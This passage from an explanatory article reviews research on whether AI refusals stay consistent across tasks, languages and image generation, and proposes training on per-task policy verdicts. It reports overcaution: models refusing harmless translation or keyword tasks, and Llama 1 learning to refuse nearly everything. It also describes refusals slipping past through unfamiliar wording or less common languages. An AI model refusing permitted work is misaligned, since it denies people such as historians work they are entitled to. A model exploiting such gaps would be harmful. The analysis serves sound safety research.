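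The finding is much weaker in the other two models the researchers tested. One direction captured 78.9% of harmful refusals and 74.6% of over-refusals in Qwen2.5 7B, and 73.5% and 67.3% in Gemma 3 4B. All three models are small. Harmful refusals and over-refusals also overlap, since a refusal to translate a harmful text could count as either under their definitions.

The refusal rates are easier to interpret. The table shows how often Llama refused tasks that Maskey and colleagues consider harmless.

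| Task | Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | 49 | 36.7% |
| Label the sentiment | 47 | 27.7% |
| Pick out keywords | 645 | 24.0% |
| Draft a message from the text | 186 | 6.5% |
| Label each word's part of speech | 186 | 1.6% |
| Shuffle the words | 186 | 0.5% |

The model refused to list a text's keywords 15 times as often as it refused to list its parts of speech, even though the keyword list contains only a few of the text's words and the parts-of-speech list contains all of them in order. The opposite would be expected if the model were refusing in order to withhold harmful material. Training may have linked refusals with the familiar tasks at the top of the table but not with the unusual ones at the bottom, though the study doesn't test that explanation.

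A developer who corrects a model's behavior on one task may therefore leave its behavior on the others unchanged. A model that stops refusing to translate the memoir could still refuse to pick out its keywords.

### Refusals learned in words may not cover pictures

A model can also draw something from memory that it can't describe accurately. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, asked ChatGPT to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. ChatGPT got 45% of the items on a checklist wrong in its descriptions, compared with about 6% in its drawings.

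The same split can affect refusals. Aerni and colleagues took a small model that can both write and draw, and used text to train it to refuse requests for one kind of picture. Its refusals depended more on the wording of the request than on what the picture would show. The model usually refused when a request named the subject in ordinary words, but much less often when the wording was unfamiliar, and it could still draw the subject.

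The researchers created this gap on purpose, in a model without the filters used in commercial products, so their result doesn't show how often those products fail. But it is a good reason not to assume that a model trained not to describe something has also learned not to draw it. Checking the finished picture, as OpenAI does, can catch some of what the training misses.

### When refusals don't carry over to another language

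There is more evidence about whether refusals carry over between languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues took two Llama models whose refusals other developers had removed, and trained them to refuse again using different mixes of languages. They tested both models in all 12 languages.

After training only in English, the larger, 70-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 9.06% of test questions in six less widely used languages, including Polish and Latvian. After training on all 12 languages equally, the rate was 0.77%. In Slovenian, the rates were 19.8% and 1.47%.

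The balanced training used 12 times as many examples, which could explain part of the improvement. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because training on a mix of six widely used languages used six times as many examples as the English training and still left the rate at 5.18%.

The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, did better after English-only training (3.29%) than after balanced training (5.98%), but it also became much worse at answering in the user's language. The share of replies in the right language dropped by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, so a Slovak user, for example, might not have been able to read a refusal.

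These results are about new languages, so they are only indirect evidence about new tasks. They do show that training can carry over in one model but not in another from the same family.

### Adding more tasks to safety training

If safety examples cover only questions, the obvious remedy is to include other tasks. Fu and Xiao had helped find that Llama 2 would summarize more harmful documents than it would translate, and they tried to fix this in *Cross-Task Defense*.

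Fu and colleagues collected 2,000 harmful documents and used a version of Llama 2 with strong safeguards to write a refusal for each. They paired the documents with five tasks: summarizing, translating, labeling sentiment, correcting capitalization, and judging whether one sentence follows another. They mixed between 10 and 2,000 refusals with 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained small versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 on the mixture.

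Refusals learned on one task partly carried over to the others. After training on 10 refusals to summarize, Llama 2 still carried out 93.5% of requests for the other four tasks on harmful documents. After training on 500, it carried out 38%. Spreading the refusals across all five tasks could work better than concentrating them on one. After training on 500 refusals to correct capitalization, Llama 2 still corrected it in 75% of harmful documents, but with 500 refusals divided among the five tasks, it did so in only 30%.

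The cost was severe for Llama 1. The table shows how often each model agreed to summarize ordinary news articles after the mixed training.

| Refusals in training | Llama 1 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 97% |
| 100 | 98% | 97% |
| 500 | 29% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 97% |
| 2,000 | 9% | 97% |

Llama 1 learned to refuse nearly everything, including news, even though most of its training examples were harmless requests with helpful answers. Llama 2 didn't, so this outcome isn't inevitable. Both models are now very old.

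A bigger problem is that the researchers paired every task on a harmful document with a refusal. A model that learned this perfectly would refuse to label the 1930s leaflet for an archivist. The procedure doesn't require these pairings. A developer could use it to train a model to label and translate the leaflet but refuse to write a new one, if that was the developer's policy.

### Training on a written policy

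Conveying such a policy through examples alone would take a lot of them, because the model has to work out the rule behind each answer. OpenAI addressed this in December 2024 with deliberative alignment, which trains a model on the text of the policy itself. The method has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it requests together with the relevant part of the policy, and record its reasoning and its answers.
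3. Delete the policy from these records and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided.
4. Reward good answers, using a second model that can consult the policy.

OpenAI used this method for its o1 model and reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. But the model has to reason before it answers, which takes time and computing power.

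In one of OpenAI's examples, a user gives o1 a coded message asking how to take payments the police can't trace, and tells it to complete the request without printing the decoded text. The model decodes the message in its reasoning, checks the policy and refuses because an answer would help someone break the law. A model that reasons like this could also consider whether a user only wanted a message translated. But OpenAI selects the policy text by category of harm, so the task will matter only if the rules for that category mention it.

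*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train a model on a new policy without collecting examples of good answers. A strong model first writes requests that would violate the policy. The researchers then use two copies of the model they want to train: a teacher, which receives the policy with every request, and a student, which doesn't. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next word toward the teacher's. Eventually the student should behave as if it had been given the policy.

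To avoid wasting effort, they keep only the requests on which the policy makes the most difference. They score each request as follows, with both terms calculated from the student's probabilities and averaged over the length of the answer:

score = log-probability of the student's own answer − log-probability of the teacher's answer

A high score means that the student would be unlikely to give the teacher's answer without help.

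The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. The first column of figures is the average share of harmful requests that succeeded across four tests, and the second is the share of safe but alarming-sounding questions the model answered.

| Version | Harmful requests that succeeded | Safe questions answered | Math score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.5% | 94.4% | 53.4% |
| Policy placed in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 54.2% |
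| Ordinary training on safe answers | 8.0% | 81.6% | 40.4% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 54.2% |

PolicyAlign made the model safer than ordinary training did, with less over-refusal and no loss in mathematics. But the share of safe questions the model answered still fell by 5.6 percentage points. Wu and colleagues tested only single text requests, and they note that real policies may be ambiguous or overlap.

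A more serious limitation for coherence is that their training requests all violate the policy. A model could learn from them when to refuse, but it would get no practice at the transformations that a policy allows. A developer could fix this by generating permitted requests as well. The scoring formula should then pick out requests the student wrongly refuses as well as those it wrongly fulfills. If the student refuses to translate the memoir but the teacher, which is given the policy, translates it, the student would probably assign the translation a low probability, so the request would score highly and stay in the training set.

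### Judging the answer instead of the request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed what it rewarded when training GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier safety training had centered on whether a request seemed malicious, so o3 fully answered a technical question about pyrotechnics but refused a blunter version that asked for the same information.

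The newer method judges the answer. For safety-related requests, one score measures how well the answer complies with the policy, and another measures how much it helps the user. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Take a user who supplies the dangerous instructions and asks for a summary. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
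|---|---|---|---|
| Lists every step in order | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Explains what the document is and notes that it leaves out the steps | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The model gets the highest reward for giving as much of the summary as the policy allows. But if the user says they want to hurt someone, the model should refuse under OpenAI's policy, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable.

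To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with the old approach and one with the new. Human reviewers compared how the two models answered 2,000 real ChatGPT requests about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the old one, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The new model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit activity, although its mistakes there were probably less harmful.

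*GPT-5 Thinking* also did better than o3, though the two differ in much more than their safety training. On questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of its unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work by other researchers that aims for explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

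Judging the answer works well when different tasks produce the same result. If a translation and a close paraphrase of the dangerous instructions contain the same steps, both get a safety score of zero, while a sentiment label gets full marks. Yuan and colleagues break their results down by the user's intent and the type of harm but not by task, so their results don't show whether GPT-5 became more coherent across tasks.

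The method has two weaknesses for translation. An English translation of the 1930s leaflet may look like a newly written one, so a grader also has to consider the request. OpenAI's graders do see the request, but they can distinguish the two cases only if the policy does. The reward could also encourage a model to drop offensive sentences from a translation, because the result would look safe and a grader might miss the omission. OpenAI counts a transparent refusal as helpful, which may reduce this risk, but a grader for translations should also compare the output with the original.

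### A training example: the memoir under six tasks

These methods could be combined to train coherent refusals, though the proposal below is untested. Researchers have tested mixed tasks, written policies and rewards for safe answers, but the studies above don't report training a model to give different answers on different tasks involving the same text.

A developer would start with a policy that gives a verdict and a reason for each combination of content and task. OpenAI's formal framework for model behavior, the Model Spec, already does some of this through its transformation exception. Anthropic's constitution gives Claude considerations to weigh, so Anthropic would have to work out more of the verdicts itself.

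The passage about the Austrian officers makes a good first set of examples.

| Task | Request | Answer to train | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing anew | A scene about the shooting for a school play | Write it, with violence suited to the audience | It depicts a historical event without promoting violence |
| Drawing | An ink drawing for a lecture | Draw it, without close-up wounds unless the user wants them | Nobody could take it for a photograph of the event |
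| Captioning | A description of an old engraving of the shooting, for a blind reader | Describe who is shooting whom, including visible injuries | A sighted reader would see the same things |
| Translating | The whole passage in English | Translate every sentence, including the word "infidels" | The words are Osman Agha's, and a reader who needs the translation can't see what is missing |
| Summarizing | One paragraph for a catalog | Include the murders and the officers' failure to stop them all | Without the murders, the shooting makes no sense |
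| Editing | Corrected spelling in a typed copy | Correct the spelling and nothing else | Historians need the original wording as evidence |

To turn a row into training data, the developer would give the model the passage, the request and the policy, and ask it to reason about the task before answering. A reviewer would check that the model's reasoning supports its answer. The developer would then delete the policy and train on the rest, as in deliberative alignment.

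All six verdicts are to comply, so a model trained on this passage alone might learn to comply with everything. It also needs texts for which the verdicts differ. It would learn to translate the leaflet with a short note but refuse to write a new version. It would learn to label the dangerous instructions and summarize them without the steps, but refuse to fill in what is missing.

A model should translate the girl's report in the memoir that she was sexually assaulted, and can summarize it plainly, but it should refuse to turn the report into a sexual scene or picture. The scene would fall under OpenAI's ban on sexual content involving minors, which, as *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* notes, also covers transformations. A model that learned only that the memoir is safe would wrongly produce the scene, and one that learned only to avoid the subject would wrongly refuse to translate the report.

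The developer should keep some combinations out of training and use them as a test. For instance, it could train on translations and summaries of the leaflet and then ask for a caption of a scanned copy. If the model refuses, it has probably memorized answers for particular tasks without learning the reason behind them. The results for Slovenian show that good behavior on the training examples doesn't guarantee good behavior elsewhere.

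### Why the target has to be the policy verdict

The simpler approach of penalizing a model whenever its refusal rates differ between tasks on the same content could make it refuse more. If a model refuses 90% of requests to translate the memoir and 10% of requests to summarize it, training can eliminate the penalty by raising the second figure to 90%, which would leave the historian worse off. Llama 1's response to mixed training shows how easily a model can drift toward refusing everything, even without such a penalty.

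The penalty also applies to differences that a policy requires. Suppose the policy allows a model to translate the leaflet but not to write a new one. The table compares three models, using invented refusal rates. The last column shows the distance between the refusal rate r and the verdict p, |r − p|, averaged over the two tasks.

| Model | Refuses to translate | Refuses to write a new leaflet | Raw gap | Average distance from the verdicts |
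|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Refuses nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mostly follows the policy | 10% | 90% | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A penalty on the raw gap would favor either of the first two models over the third, the only one useful to a historian but not to a propagandist. A penalty on the distance from the verdicts ranks the three correctly. It reaches zero only when a model gives the right answer on both tasks, so a model that refuses everything no longer gets a perfect score.

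A verdict of 0 or 1 can't describe a partial answer, so for those the developer could use OpenAI's method of multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score. The grader would score safety against the rule for the particular task. A translation of the leaflet would then score 1 for safety and a newly written leaflet would score 0, even if they shared most of their sentences.

This would take a lot of work, since 300 texts and six tasks require up to 1,800 verdicts, and reviewers will disagree about some of them. A written rule, such as allowing a model to correct the spelling in any historical document, can settle many verdicts at once. The developer could leave disputed combinations of text and task out of training until someone decides the policy, because contradictory verdicts would teach the model to refuse unpredictably.

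The developer would also have to give the filter the task and the text's source as well as the text itself, or let the model override low-severity flags. Otherwise, even if training taught Gemini to translate every sentence of the memoir, its filter would still block the one about the blacksmith's workshop.
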